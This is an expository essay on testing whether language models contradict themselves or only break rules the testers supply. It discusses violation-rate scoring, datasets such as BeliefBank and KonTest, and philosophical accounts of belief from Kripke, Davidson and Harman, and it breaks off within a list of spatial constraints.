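# Testing Whether a Language Model Contradicts Itself or Only Breaks a Rule It Does Not Know

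## How inconsistency in a model's answers is scored

Consistency testing checks whether a language model's answers are compatible with each other, which is separate from whether they are accurate. A model could be wrong about every bird without contradicting itself. Another could be right about most things but give some pairs of answers that cannot both be true, which makes it hard to say what, if anything, the model takes to be true.

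In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, yes/no questions about animals and plants. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that a pine is a vertebrate. These answers contradict each other only given the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. Most readers supply that rule themselves, but neither answer states it. Without it, the two answers are as compatible as "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is tall". The researchers provided the rule, and the experiment did not establish whether Macaw had it too.

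Some answers contradict each other without any such rule. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is *not* an organism. The word "not" is enough to make those answers contradictory. However, much of the work on consistency relies on rules like the one about pines, and the usual scoring method takes those rules for granted.

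### Beliefs and constraints

In scoring, a *belief* is a statement that the model treats as true by some stated test. The simplest test is whether the model answers "yes" when asked if the statement is true. This definition is operational and implies nothing about an inner life. An early draft of the BeliefBank paper, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), similarly says that a system appears to believe something if it acts as if it were true, and that it can do so to a greater or lesser degree. The final paper records each belief as a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1 for the belief's strength, as in ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9). A "no" also counts as a belief, so if the model denies that a poodle is a bird, the record holds the belief that a poodle is not a bird. Macaw, the model used in the paper, could choose only between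 "yes" and "no", so it could not suspend judgement.

Other papers define belief differently. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, infer beliefs from a model's internal state with a classifier that sorts statements into true, false and neither, so there can be statements the model neither believes nor disbelieves. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as one hidden number between 0 and 1. They estimate it from some of a model's responses to a case and check whether it predicts the others. They used 16 prompts per case, with cases about screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments. For highly capable models, the single number ordered the held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons;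 for weaker models it did much worse. They also found that a probability stated by a capable model is a fairly good measurement of the hidden number. This gives some support for asking a capable model what it believes, though a single "yes" to one wording is still a noisy measurement.

A *constraint* is a rule that links the truth of statements, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", where X can be any animal or plant in the test. An *external constraint* comes from the testers, a database or another model. A constraint is *applicable* when the model believes its "if" part. Mutual exclusion takes two constraints because the reverse rule, "if X is a fish, X is not a bird", has a different "if" part.

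### The violation rate

The standard score is the *violation rate*, written τ (the Greek letter tau):

τ = applicable constraints whose "then" part the model does not believe ÷ all applicable constraints

Consistency is then 1 − τ. Suppose, to take invented answers, that a model says "yes" to a pine being a tree, a plant and a vertebrate, and "no" to its being an animal or a bird. Five constraints give this:

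| Constraint, with X = a pine | "If" part | "Then" part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X is a tree, X is a plant | believed | believed | satisfied |
| If X is a plant, X is not a vertebrate | believed | not believed | violated |
| If X is a vertebrate, X is not a plant | believed | not believed | violated |
| If X is a vertebrate, X is an animal | believed | not believed | violated |
| If X is a bird, X has wings | not believed | does not matter | not applicable |

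Four constraints apply and the answers violate three, so τ is 3/4. One wrong answer, the "yes" about vertebrates, causes all three violations. If that answer were "no", the two constraints that begin "if X is a vertebrate" would no longer apply, the one about plants would be satisfied, and τ would fall to 0/2. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how many answers are wrong, since one wrong answer can violate many constraints.

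The measure comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* by Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019). Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", and that contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". So the first sentence should contradict the third, but a model they tested broke this rule.

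They proposed two rates. The global rate, ρ, is the share of all examples in which some constraint fails. An if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, though, so a model can lower ρ simply by seldom triggering the rule. The conditional rate τ avoids this by counting only the examples in which an "if" part holds. The difference can be large. One of their models, a version of BERT trained on two standard datasets, broke the rule that contradiction runs both ways in 18.1 per cent of all sentence pairs, but in 59.6 per cent of the pairs to which the rule applied. (Li and colleagues counted groups of sentences; Kassner and colleagues later counted single constraints, as in the table above.)

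Even on τ, a model that knows very little can score well. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained Macaw further on a set of statements, far more of them false than true, and the resulting model tended to call any statement false. Its F1 score, which measures how well a model picks out the true statements on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.03, but its consistency score fell only from 0.83 to 0.72.

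### BeliefBank as the standard case

BeliefBank is outdated as a test of current models because it tested a version of Macaw with 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. BeliefBank's definitions and data are still useful, and they show clearly where constraints come from.

Kassner and colleagues collected entries on 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They turned each entry into an implication, so (dog, HasA, tail) became "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and filtered the results by hand, which left 1,836 implications. They also used the category trees in ConceptNet and in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and assumed that concepts directly under the same heading exclude each other. This gave 388 pairs with two constraints each, which brought the total to 2,612 constraints.

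The testers then took 85 animals and plants, labelled a set of starting facts about each by hand, and used the constraints to infer labels for further statements. This produced 12,525 labelled facts, which they call "silver" because the rules have exceptions. The same constraints produce the consistency score and much of the answer key, so a model that does not share the testers' rules can lose marks for both consistency and accuracy.

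Macaw's raw answers met 72.5 per cent of the applicable constraints by the end of the test, so τ was 27.5 per cent. A model that answered by tossing a coin would meet about half of the simple if-then constraints that applied to it. The answers were also run through a constraint solver, a program that flips stored answers to break as few constraints and override as few of the model's confident answers as possible. This raised the share of constraints met to about 96 per cent and the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8 on a scale of 100. The solver imposed the testers' rules on the answers without altering the model.

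### What the score leaves out

The score τ depends only on the model's answers and the testers' constraints, not on whether the model accepts those constraints. A *held constraint* is one that the model accepts, even if it does not always apply it. Only a violation of a held constraint is an *internal inconsistency*, a clash among the model's own beliefs. Any other violation shows that the model lacks the rule or disagrees with it. Lacking a rule may be a serious gap in knowledge, but it is not an internal inconsistency and needs a different fix.

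The same invented answers about a pine give different rates of internal inconsistency depending on which constraints the model holds. If it holds all of them, the rate is the full τ of 75 per cent. If it has no rule against a plant being a vertebrate, two of the violations are no longer contradictions, and the model violates one of the two applicable constraints it holds. If it also lacks the rule that vertebrates are animals, the only applicable constraint left is the one about trees, which it satisfies, so the rate is zero. BeliefBank's published scores don't show how much of Macaw's 27.5 per cent is internal inconsistency and how much comes from constraints Macaw doesn't hold.

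Li and colleagues call predictions inconsistent "if they do not follow a known rule", but do not say who must know the rule. They also prove that when every constraint is simply a labelled example ("this pair is a contradiction"), ρ and τ both equal the model's ordinary error rate. They present this as a merit, and it is a neat mathematical result. But a score that reduces to the error rate when the rules are simple facts measures how far the model agrees with the testers.

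Later authors have often described this score differently. Calanzone and colleagues start from the problem that language models contradict themselves, and they propose training a model to agree with external facts and rules. They score the outcome with 1 − τ on BeliefBank's constraints and call it "self-consistency", explained as consistency "based on the model's own beliefs". That description is only partly right, because the implications that link the model's beliefs come from ConceptNet and WordNet. The abstract of a later paper on the same method, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, repeats both the problem and the proposed solution.

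Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, generate their tests from knowledge graphs, but the experiment's designers still choose the constraints. They improve the scoring by correcting for chance. An if-then rule is true for three of the four possible combinations of true and false, so random answers satisfy it 75 per cent of the time. Random answers satisfy a rule that exactly one of two statements is true 50 per cent of the time. The corrected score credits a model only where it beats the baseline for that rule. On "exactly one" rules about places (Paris is in France or in Germany), the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 12 billion parameters, beat chance in only 23.8 per cent of examples. The correction accounts for how easily a constraint can be satisfied by chance, but not for whether the model holds that constraint.

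In medicine, the external rules can be professional conventions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, scored models for "logical consistency" against the rules of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Those rules turn detailed answers about a clinical trial into a rating of its risk of bias in five areas. The researchers compared each model's direct ratings with the ratings that Cochrane's rules derive from its detailed answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models, the two matched in 87.61 per cent of the area ratings, and the model followed the rules at every step from the detailed questions to the overall verdict in 45.13 per cent of assessments. These scores are useful to a hospital that has adopted Cochrane's method, because it needs the rules followed whether or not the model agrees with them. They are weaker evidence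 that the model contradicts itself, since a reader could weigh the same details differently from Cochrane and still be coherent.

The choice of rule can also greatly change the result for the same model. In *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasting bias, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule that an event is at least as probable as that event together with another one. But 29.2 per cent of the time, it broke the dose-response rule that an estimate should keep moving in one direction as the dose rises. An overall "inconsistency rate" for Opus 4.6 would mostly reflect how many items the testers had included for each rule.

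Near the end of the BeliefBank paper, Kassner and colleagues suggested treating constraints as beliefs and asking the model about them, with questions such as "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" or "Do dogs have tails?" They wanted to avoid collecting rules by hand. The method would also show whether the model was breaking its own rules or only the researchers', though they did not propose it for that purpose. They warned that it risked "adding extra noise", a reasonable concern, since the model leaned towards "yes".

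### Two meanings of probing, and the order of work

One way to look for a rule in a model is to ask the model about it. The literature calls this "probing", but it also uses the word for a different method. In the BeliefBank paper, probing means posing true/false questions. In work on the internals of models, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to predict some property such as the grammatical role of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this definition and counts such probes among the field's most widely used tools. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes both practices as probing.

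Asking a model questions and reading its activations with a classifier can give opposite results. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, call these methods "verbal probes" and "internal probes" and used both to recover hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card. The verbal probes did worse in four of five comparisons. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether statements followed from given premises. The model said "yes" on all 1,200 trials and was right on exactly half of them, while a classifier reading its activations was right on 89.8 per cent. The claim "probing shows that the model can tell" would be false of that model if "probing" means asking it questions, and arguably true if it means reading its activations. It is safer to use *question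 test* for asking the model about a constraint and *internal probe* only for the classifier.

To separate contradiction from ignorance, an evaluator must first decide what would make a contradiction the model's own. The next step is to check that the constraints are true, since a model can't be blamed for breaking a false one, and that its answers are steady enough to count as beliefs. The evaluator then applies the question test. A constraint that passes is an *endorsed constraint*. Endorsement is evidence, but not proof, that the model holds the rule. A *use test* checks whether the rule affects the model's other answers, and if the activations are accessible, an internal probe can check for an effect there too. The evaluator needs these results to divide the violations and report how often the model breaks the constraints it holds separately from how often it breaks the rest.

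## When a contradiction belongs to the model

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether Ana works for Firm A and "no" when asked whether she works for Firm B. Both answers were correct when the model's training data ended. Firm B then merged with Firm A and took over all of its staff, so everyone who works for Firm A now works for Firm B too. An evaluator who has read about the merger writes the constraint "if X works for Firm A, X works for Firm B", applies it to Ana and records a violation.

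The violation involves three statements:

1. Ana works for Firm A (p).
2. If Ana works for Firm A, she works for Firm B (if p, then q).
3. Ana does not work for Firm B (not q).

Philosophers call a set like this an *inconsistent triad* because any two of the statements can be true together, but all three cannot. Statements 1 and 3 were both true before the merger, and 2 and 3 would both be true if Ana had left Firm A. The model believes 1 and 3 but has never come across 2, which the evaluator supplied, so the contradiction is between the model's beliefs and the evaluator's. The model contradicts itself only if it believes all three statements at the same time.

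The phrase "at the same time" needs care when applied to language models. If one conversation includes a news report about the merger and another does not, the model may hold the constraint only in the first. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a model's beliefs belong to the base model, to one running instance with its particular context, or to something in between, such as a persona. They find that beliefs change meaningfully while a model deliberates, so it is sometimes useful to treat instances separately. Evaluators should therefore test for the constraint under the same conditions in which they ask the questions about Ana.

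### Four explanations of one violation

If the story about the merger changes a little, the same two answers can have quite different causes.

| Explanation | What happened in Ana's case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the constraint | Its training data ended before the merger | Supply the news, by a search tool or further training |
| The model rejects the constraint | It has information about the merger, but takes Firm A to be a subsidiary that still employs its own staff | Check who is right, then correct either the model or the test |
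| The model holds the constraint but did not apply it | It states correctly that all of Firm A's staff moved to Firm B, but still answers "no" about Ana | Make the model use what it has, for example by checking its answers against each other |
| The model read a question differently | It took "Firm B" to mean the separate company that existed before the merger, or took the second question to be about another Ana | Reword the question, with dates and full names |

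Only the third case is an internal inconsistency. It is worrying because the model already has the rule, so more information would not help, and we cannot assume that a model's answers will follow a rule just because the model has it. But it is also the only error in the table that the model could find without outside help.

A missing constraint gives less reason to distrust the model's reasoning, but the model will probably still be wrong about everyone at Firm A and about other companies that have merged since its training ended. Rejection is harder to judge. A company can own another without employing its staff, so the model might be right and the evaluator wrong. If the model is wrong, one sentence of correction may not be enough to change its answers. A misread question is weak evidence about the model's beliefs, although a model that often misreads questions is still hard to use.

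Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. They found that such clashes are much less common in the most capable models. In weaker models, the two responses can sometimes be understood as expressing the same underlying belief on mismatched scales. The clash then comes from how the model turns its belief into an answer, and it is easy to misread as a conflict between beliefs.

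Supplying a missing constraint can also create a contradiction. Once the model is given the report of the merger, it has all three statements of the triad and must give one up, but logic does not determine which. The philosopher Gilbert Harman makes this point in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), where he distinguishes logical proof from reasoning, which he understands as the revision of beliefs. Someone who believes p and "if p, then q" need not come to believe q. If q is absurd, it is better to drop one of the other two beliefs. The model might conclude that Ana works for Firm B. If it has good evidence that she doesn't, it might instead conclude that she has left Firm A or that the report of the merger is wrong. A repair that always forces the "then" part to be true would sometimes replace a correct answer with a false one.

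### Pierre and the missing link

*A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke, 1979) describes the best-known philosophical case of this kind, a man named Pierre who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears good things about a distant city and says, "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours without translating from French. He now says, "London is not pretty." He still stands by his French sentence because he assumes "Londres" and "London" are two different cities.

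Kripke does not claim to know whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. He considers discounting what Pierre says in French, what he says in English, both or neither, and finds every option unacceptable. But he insists that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen" and that it would be wrong to convict him of inconsistency. Pierre could be a leading logician and still be unable to find his mistake by thinking, because nothing he believes connects the two names. According to Kripke, we blame people more for contradicting themselves than for being wrong, because anyone can in principle notice and correct their own contradictions.

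A variant of the case has the same structure as the merger. In France, Pierre says that if New York is pretty, so is "Londres". In London, he says that "London" is not pretty. Anyone who knows that the two names refer to one city can infer from Pierre's premises that New York is not pretty. Pierre cannot, and Kripke adds that it would be a fallacy for him to do so. Similarly, a model that had not heard of the merger would be guessing if it inferred "Ana works for Firm B" from "Ana works for Firm A". The model arguably has a better defence than Pierre, because its two answers were once both true, whereas his two opinions never could have been, since "Londres" and "London" always named the same city.

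*What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* (Lewis, 1981) replies to Kripke with a story in which everything Pierre believes is true. Bristol is rebuilt as a beautiful city and renamed in honour of a Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French call it "Londres". Meanwhile, London decays until only slums remain. If someone persuaded Pierre that this was the real world, nothing about it would surprise him, except perhaps that he had been right about everything. Lewis concludes that the apparent inconsistency comes from how we report Pierre's beliefs, not from the beliefs themselves. His method also works for the model, because a world in which the merger never happened fits both of its answers. If the model also holds the constraint, no world fits both answers and the constraint.

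*Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* notes that a popular reply to Kripke's verdict is that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and Pierre may be one of them. On that view, one could say that the model had contradictory beliefs as soon as the firms merged. It would still need to learn about the merger rather than improve its logic.

### Inconsistent by whose standards

In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), which appears in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Donald Davidson asks whose standards make someone irrational. He says that no factual belief is irrational by itself, however strange it looks to others. In his view, a person is clearly irrational only when their beliefs are inconsistent "according to principles held by the agent himself". Otherwise, calling them irrational may only express disagreement.

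Davidson's main example is a mistake of his own. He lived in a row of identical houses, and one day he walked into the house next door, believing it was his. His neighbour's wife was in the living room and offered him a drink, which he thought was kind of her. He noticed that the furniture had moved and that some of it was new, and he assumed his wife was responsible. Eventually he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own and realised where he was. His belief that he was at home was not irrational in itself, and he did not see the odd details as evidence against it. But he accepted that one should consider alternatives when explanations become far-fetched, and he had not done so. He counts this as inner inconsistency, even though he was unaware of it at the time. The third explanation in the table is the same kind of failure.

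On Davidson's view, someone caught in a contradiction can't excuse it by saying that they don't accept the rule against contradictions, because some principles are not optional. A belief's identity depends partly on its logical relations to other beliefs. If someone supposedly believes that it is about to rain but draws none of the usual conclusions, it becomes unclear that they believe it at all. So every thinker holds the basic principles of logic without having chosen them, and need not be able to state them.

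Davidson admits that there is no definite list of such principles, and some of his own candidates are debatable, such as the rule that preferences should not run in a circle. Suppose a renter prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, the medium one to a small one at $600, and the small one to the large one. The renter can say that their choice depends on which houses are available, and Davidson concedes that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with this. His general point is still useful for testing models. The more basic a rule is, the less sense it makes to ask for separate evidence that a thinker holds it. The rule about Firm A's staff is far from basic, since a perfectly rational person could live a long life without it.

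His argument also assumes that the thinker has beliefs, and he would not have accepted a language model's answers as enough to show that it does. In an essay on Turing's test in the same book, he argues that typed answers alone cannot show that a computer means anything by its words. Some evidence suggests that current models have the background of order his theory requires. Dies and colleagues measured models' beliefs and conditional probabilities and found little exact coherence, but modest adjustments were generally enough to make them coherent.

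### Why a believer need not believe every consequence

An agent can hold a constraint without having worked out everything that follows from it. A set of beliefs is *closed* under entailment if it includes everything those beliefs entail, and an agent with such beliefs is *logically omniscient*. No finite agent can store all of these beliefs explicitly, because even "Ana works for Firm A" entails infinitely many statements, such as "Ana works for Firm A or it is raining in Lima". Harman adds that even trying would be irrational, because it would fill the mind with trivia. He separates explicit beliefs from implicit ones, such as the belief that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, which most people can be said to have without ever having thought about it.

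A model that knows about the merger and where Ana works might have no explicit belief about Ana and Firm B. If it answers "I don't know", it has missed an easy inference but has not contradicted itself, because only a "no" completes the triad. The violation rate τ doesn't separate these cases, because it counts every "then" part that the model does not believe. If a test allows the model to abstain, it is better to report abstentions and denials separately.

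The length of the inference also matters. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent, and he did not realise this until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. The inconsistency was Frege's own, since he held all the axioms, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was bad at logic. We should be similarly lenient when a model misses a contradiction that takes ten steps to derive, but the one in Ana's case takes only one.

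Some inconsistency may be reasonable. Harman points out that a sensible person believes that at least one of their beliefs is false, so their beliefs cannot all be true. He also thinks that someone who finds a contradiction and sees no good way to fix it should sometimes tolerate it and keep it isolated. A contradiction rate of zero is therefore not an obvious target for a model whose answers include the claim that it can be wrong.

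To tell a real clash from a failure to think something through, Alex Worsnip proposes asking what would happen if the agent saw its own attitudes clearly. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip calls a set of attitudes incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give one up under "full transparency", that is, when the agent knows that it has all of them. People manage to stay incoherent because their minds are fragmented. In one of Worsnip's examples, someone intends to tell a friend about her partner's infidelity and knows that this means calling her today, but never puts the two thoughts together and so never plans to call. In the merger example, a model that holds the constraint should be disposed to change an answer once all three statements are in view, while a model that lacks the constraint has no reason to change either answer, even when it considers them together.

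*What (in)coherence is not* (2022) objects that Worsnip's account does not cover every combination of attitudes and counts some agents as incoherent because of a single attitude. Fullhart and Martinez's *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* offers a rival account, on which attitudes are coherent, roughly, if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once. The dispute matters less here because, on either account, the model's two answers are coherent without the constraint and the full triad is incoherent.

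### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Even if a model holds all three statements, that does not settle whether it ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that the answer depends on how developers trained it. They start from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant.

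A model with only *pre-training* has learned to predict the next piece of text. Its internal states serve that purpose if they help with the prediction, even if they represent the world falsely. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model does not generally have beliefs, and that norms of coherence do not apply to it. It is *arational*, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Because its training text is full of contradictions, coherence could even make that text harder to learn.

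Further training can change this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs and developers use the ratings to train it. If the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can then count as beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so the norm of coherence applies. The argument also covers models whose developers selected the training text for its truth, and may cover models connected to the world through something like a camera. Its weak point is the link to truth, since raters can only reward what they believe is true, a problem the researchers acknowledge and leave open.

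Their argument also complicates the third explanation in the table. Suppose the training data does include the merger, but only in a few articles, after years of articles that treat Firm A and Firm B as rivals. The model might give the new rule when the question is about the merger and fall back on the old articles when it is about Ana. That could be a failure to apply a rule it holds or an accurate reproduction of contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues think the two are hard to separate in today's models, and they suggest training models on text whose coherence the researchers control. Checking an existing corpus for contradictions instead is impractical. Even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", testing consistency is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

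More recent evidence suggests that pre-training produces more coherence than one might expect from such messy text. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families that had been pre-trained but not trained further. When given new evidence, the larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. This does not refute Hofweber and colleagues, who ask which norms apply to a model rather than how well it meets them. But it means that an evaluator can measure a pre-trained model's coherence without first deciding whether the model ought to be coherent. Whether a model holds a constraint is also a descriptive question.

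### Harm without self-contradiction

One could object that this distinction doesn't matter to users. Suppose a city council is choosing people to judge bids for a contract, including one from Firm B. The council asks the model whether Ana works for Firm B. The model answers "no" because it has never heard of the merger, and Ana joins the panel. The council now has the same conflict of interest it would have had if the model had contradicted itself.

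This objection is correct about harm. If the constraint is true and the model understood the questions, at least one of its two answers is false, whatever the model believes. Violations can therefore be a useful warning even when nobody knows their cause. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obeyed the law of total probability, a rule for combining the probabilities of separate cases. Persistent incoherence was a sign of inaccurate answers and was unrelated to how long the models reasoned. The plain violation rate may be all the council needs to decide whether a model is safe to use for a particular job.

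But an answer can be harmful without being self-contradictory. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2018) argues that debates about logic conflate three kinds of assessment: directions to a reasoner, standards for evaluating beliefs from outside, and judgements that praise or blame the reasoner. The council can reasonably apply outside standards to the model's answers. Claiming that the model contradicts itself goes further and is closer to praising or blaming the reasoner.

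### When no extra rule is needed

Requiring the model to hold the constraint seems unnecessary for direct contradictions, such as Llama-2's two answers about the albatross, because those answers conflict without any further fact that the model might not know. Davidson would agree, since the rule against contradictions is about as basic as a rule can be. An evaluator can call the answers contradictory without asking the model whether it accepts that rule.

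Testers still need to check that the model understood both questions. A model that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" to both a statement and its negation, but this is poor evidence that it believes either. Davidson makes a similar point about people: the more extreme the irrationality we attribute to someone, the less clear it is what they believe. The wording of the two questions also has to match. "Ana works for Firm A" and "Ana is not on Firm A's payroll" contradict each other only if everyone who works for the firm is on its payroll, and a freelancer might not be.

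Asking whether Ana both works and does not work for Firm A would also be a mistaken way to test for direct contradictions. Davidson thinks a person can believe p and also believe not-p, by keeping the two apart, but cannot knowingly believe the single statement "p and not-p". A model could reject the combined statement every time and still give contradictory answers when asked about each part separately.

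### The Tortoise's regress

A more abstract worry is that a model can never meet the condition. If the model must hold "if p, then q" before its answers count as a contradiction, perhaps it must also hold a second rule, that anyone who accepts p and "if p, then q" should accept q. It would then need a third rule to apply the second, and so on without end.

Carroll (1895) tells this as a story in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but refuses to accept the conclusion that obviously follows. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds a premise that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true, with the same result. By the end, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and, according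 to the Tortoise, has several million to go.

The usual lesson is that no number of premises will produce a conclusion unless the thinker is disposed to draw it. Harman accepts this, although he denies that it shows anything special about logic. An evaluator testing for consistency should therefore check both that the model has learned about the merger, which is a fact, and that it can infer q from p and "if p, then q", which is a way of reasoning. The model needs no further belief to make that inference, so the regress stops after the first rule.

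If holding a rule means being disposed to follow it, a model can still hold a rule that it sometimes breaks, because a disposition can fail occasionally. Otherwise every violation would look like evidence that the model does not hold the rule, and internal inconsistency would be impossible. Davidson asks only that thinkers follow their basic norms most of the time. Suppose a model correctly places 95 out of 100 former employees of Firm A at Firm B but gets Ana wrong. We can reasonably say that it holds the rule and slipped. If it accepts the rule when asked but gets 95 of the 100 wrong, it is more like the Tortoise. There is no sharp line between these cases, which is one reason to test whether a constraint affects the model's other answers as well as asking the model about it.

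### Which claims depend on what the model holds

Several useful claims do not depend on whether the model holds the constraint. Claiming that at least one of its answers is false requires a true constraint and properly understood questions. Claiming that the answers break an organisation's rules requires only that the organisation has those rules. Claiming that the model gave answers stating both that Ana works for Firm A and that she doesn't requires clear wording and reasonably stable answers.

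Some claims about the model depend on whether it knows about the merger. These include the claims that its own beliefs about Ana's employer are inconsistent, that it fails to use what it knows, and that it could find the mistake by checking its own answers. If the model doesn't know about the merger, all three are false, even though its violation rate is the same.

Concluding that the model doesn't know about the merger also requires more evidence than its two answers about Ana. The model might know about the merger but dispute its legal effect, or it might have failed to apply the rule this once. With only the two answers, an evaluator can report a violation but cannot yet say whether it shows ignorance or self-contradiction.

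## Choosing constraints and checking that they are true

The choice of constraint largely determines how hard it is to show that the model has contradicted itself. The constraint must also be true, because a set of correct answers can violate a false one.

### What the model has to know

Constraints can be sorted by the knowledge they require. The table's third column applies to a large general-purpose model of late 2026. For a small model, only the constraints in the first row are close to safe.

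| Kind of constraint | Example | Can an evaluator presume that the model knows it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and paraphrase | If "X is a bird" is true, "X is not a bird" is false | Yes, if the model understood both wordings |
| Arithmetic and probability | The chances of rain and of no rain add up to 1 | Yes for the rule itself, less so for long calculations with it |
| Word meaning and taxonomy | If X is a sparrow, X is a bird | Usually, for common words with clear boundaries |
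| Ordinary facts | If X is in Bavaria, X is in Germany | Only for well-known facts, and a quick check is cheap |
| Specialist, private or recent facts | If X works for Firm A, X works for Firm B | No |

Davidson's point that the most basic rules need the least separate evidence holds for the first two rows and weakens after that. The safest constraints are often not the ones users care about most. For example, a hospital wants to know whether a model follows the rules of the medical profession, which belong in the last row.

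Even in the first row, a violation can have an ordinary explanation. In *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models*, Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay (2024) asked four models from 2023 yes/no questions about places and music, wording each question in two ways. When they asked the two wordings in separate conversations, the answers differed in 24.2 per cent of cases. The models probably read the wordings differently or had no steady answer, rather than lacking the rule that two wordings of one question have the same answer.

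Richardson and colleagues found something similar with negation. They tested 12 pre-trained models on pairs such as "A Golden Retriever is a …" and "A Golden Retriever is not a …", where "dog" should be an acceptable next word in exactly one. No model beat chance on more than 23.1 per cent of the examples. But a pre-trained model predicts text, and "dog" can also follow the negated prompt, as in "A Golden Retriever is not a dog for a small flat". Some of these failures may come from treating next-word predictions as beliefs.

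The same problem may explain a stranger result in their data. On rules such as "if a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance in 79.7 per cent of examples and the largest in only 45.2 per cent. The larger models more often gave the specific word a higher probability than the general one. It is very unlikely that they had lost the information that dogs are mammals, and Richardson and colleagues warn against taking the result as a sign of worse reasoning.

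For ordinary facts, how well known a fact is matters more than how difficult it is. Rajan and colleagues took their facts from the public database Wikidata, and many were about which district or region a small place is in. The models failed to affirm 16.5 per cent of these facts in either wording. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a database still contains far more obscure villages than famous cities, so a constraint drawn at random is likely to be obscure.

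### How much the testers supply

The best-known test sets differ in how much they take from outside the model. For BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues took whole rules from a database, so a model that breaks "if X is a dog, X has a tail" may simply lack that rule.

KonTest, a method by Rajan and colleagues, uses chains of places in Wikidata, such as a village, its province and its country. It records a violation when a model affirms every link in the chain but denies that the first place is in the last. The facts come from the model's own answers, so the only external rule is that if X is in Y and Y is in Z, X is in Z. This design is better than BeliefBank's for separating contradiction from ignorance. The models broke the rule in 133 of 1,497 valid tests, or 8.9 per cent. The overall error rate that Rajan and colleagues report, 19.2 per cent, is higher mainly because it includes conflicting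 answers to different wordings of the same question.

They also report missing knowledge separately from inconsistency, which few studies do. But the correct answer to every question was "yes", so Falcon, a small model that tended to say "yes" to everything, appeared to know the most about places. It failed to affirm only 3.1 per cent of the facts, compared with 29.6 per cent for the much larger GPT-3.5.

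Their example of a broken chain also shows that the rule about chains fails when one place is only partly inside another. GPT-3.5 affirmed that Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland, but denied that Kinawley is in Ireland. Ulster is a historic province divided by the Irish border. The village of Kinawley is on the northern side, in the United Kingdom, although the parish of the same name extends into the Republic. A careful person could give all three answers by taking "Ireland" to mean the island in the second question and the state in the third. Rajan and colleagues started from a list of countries, so they presumably meant the state, and only part of Ulster is in that state.

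Another approach is to have people describe the facts. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, asked crowdworkers to sketch how the parts of 100 everyday objects fit together, with three sketches for each object. In the resulting dataset, ParRoT, a tree's trunk is above its roots and a flashlight's bulb requires the batteries. The crowdworkers supplied these relations, but the researchers supplied the constraints, which depend on what the relation words mean:

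- Symmetry: if X is next to Y, Y is next to X.
- Asymmetry: if X surrounds Y, Y does not surround X.
- Inverses: if X is above Y, Y is below X.
- Transitivity: if X is inside Y and Y is inside Z, X is inside Z.

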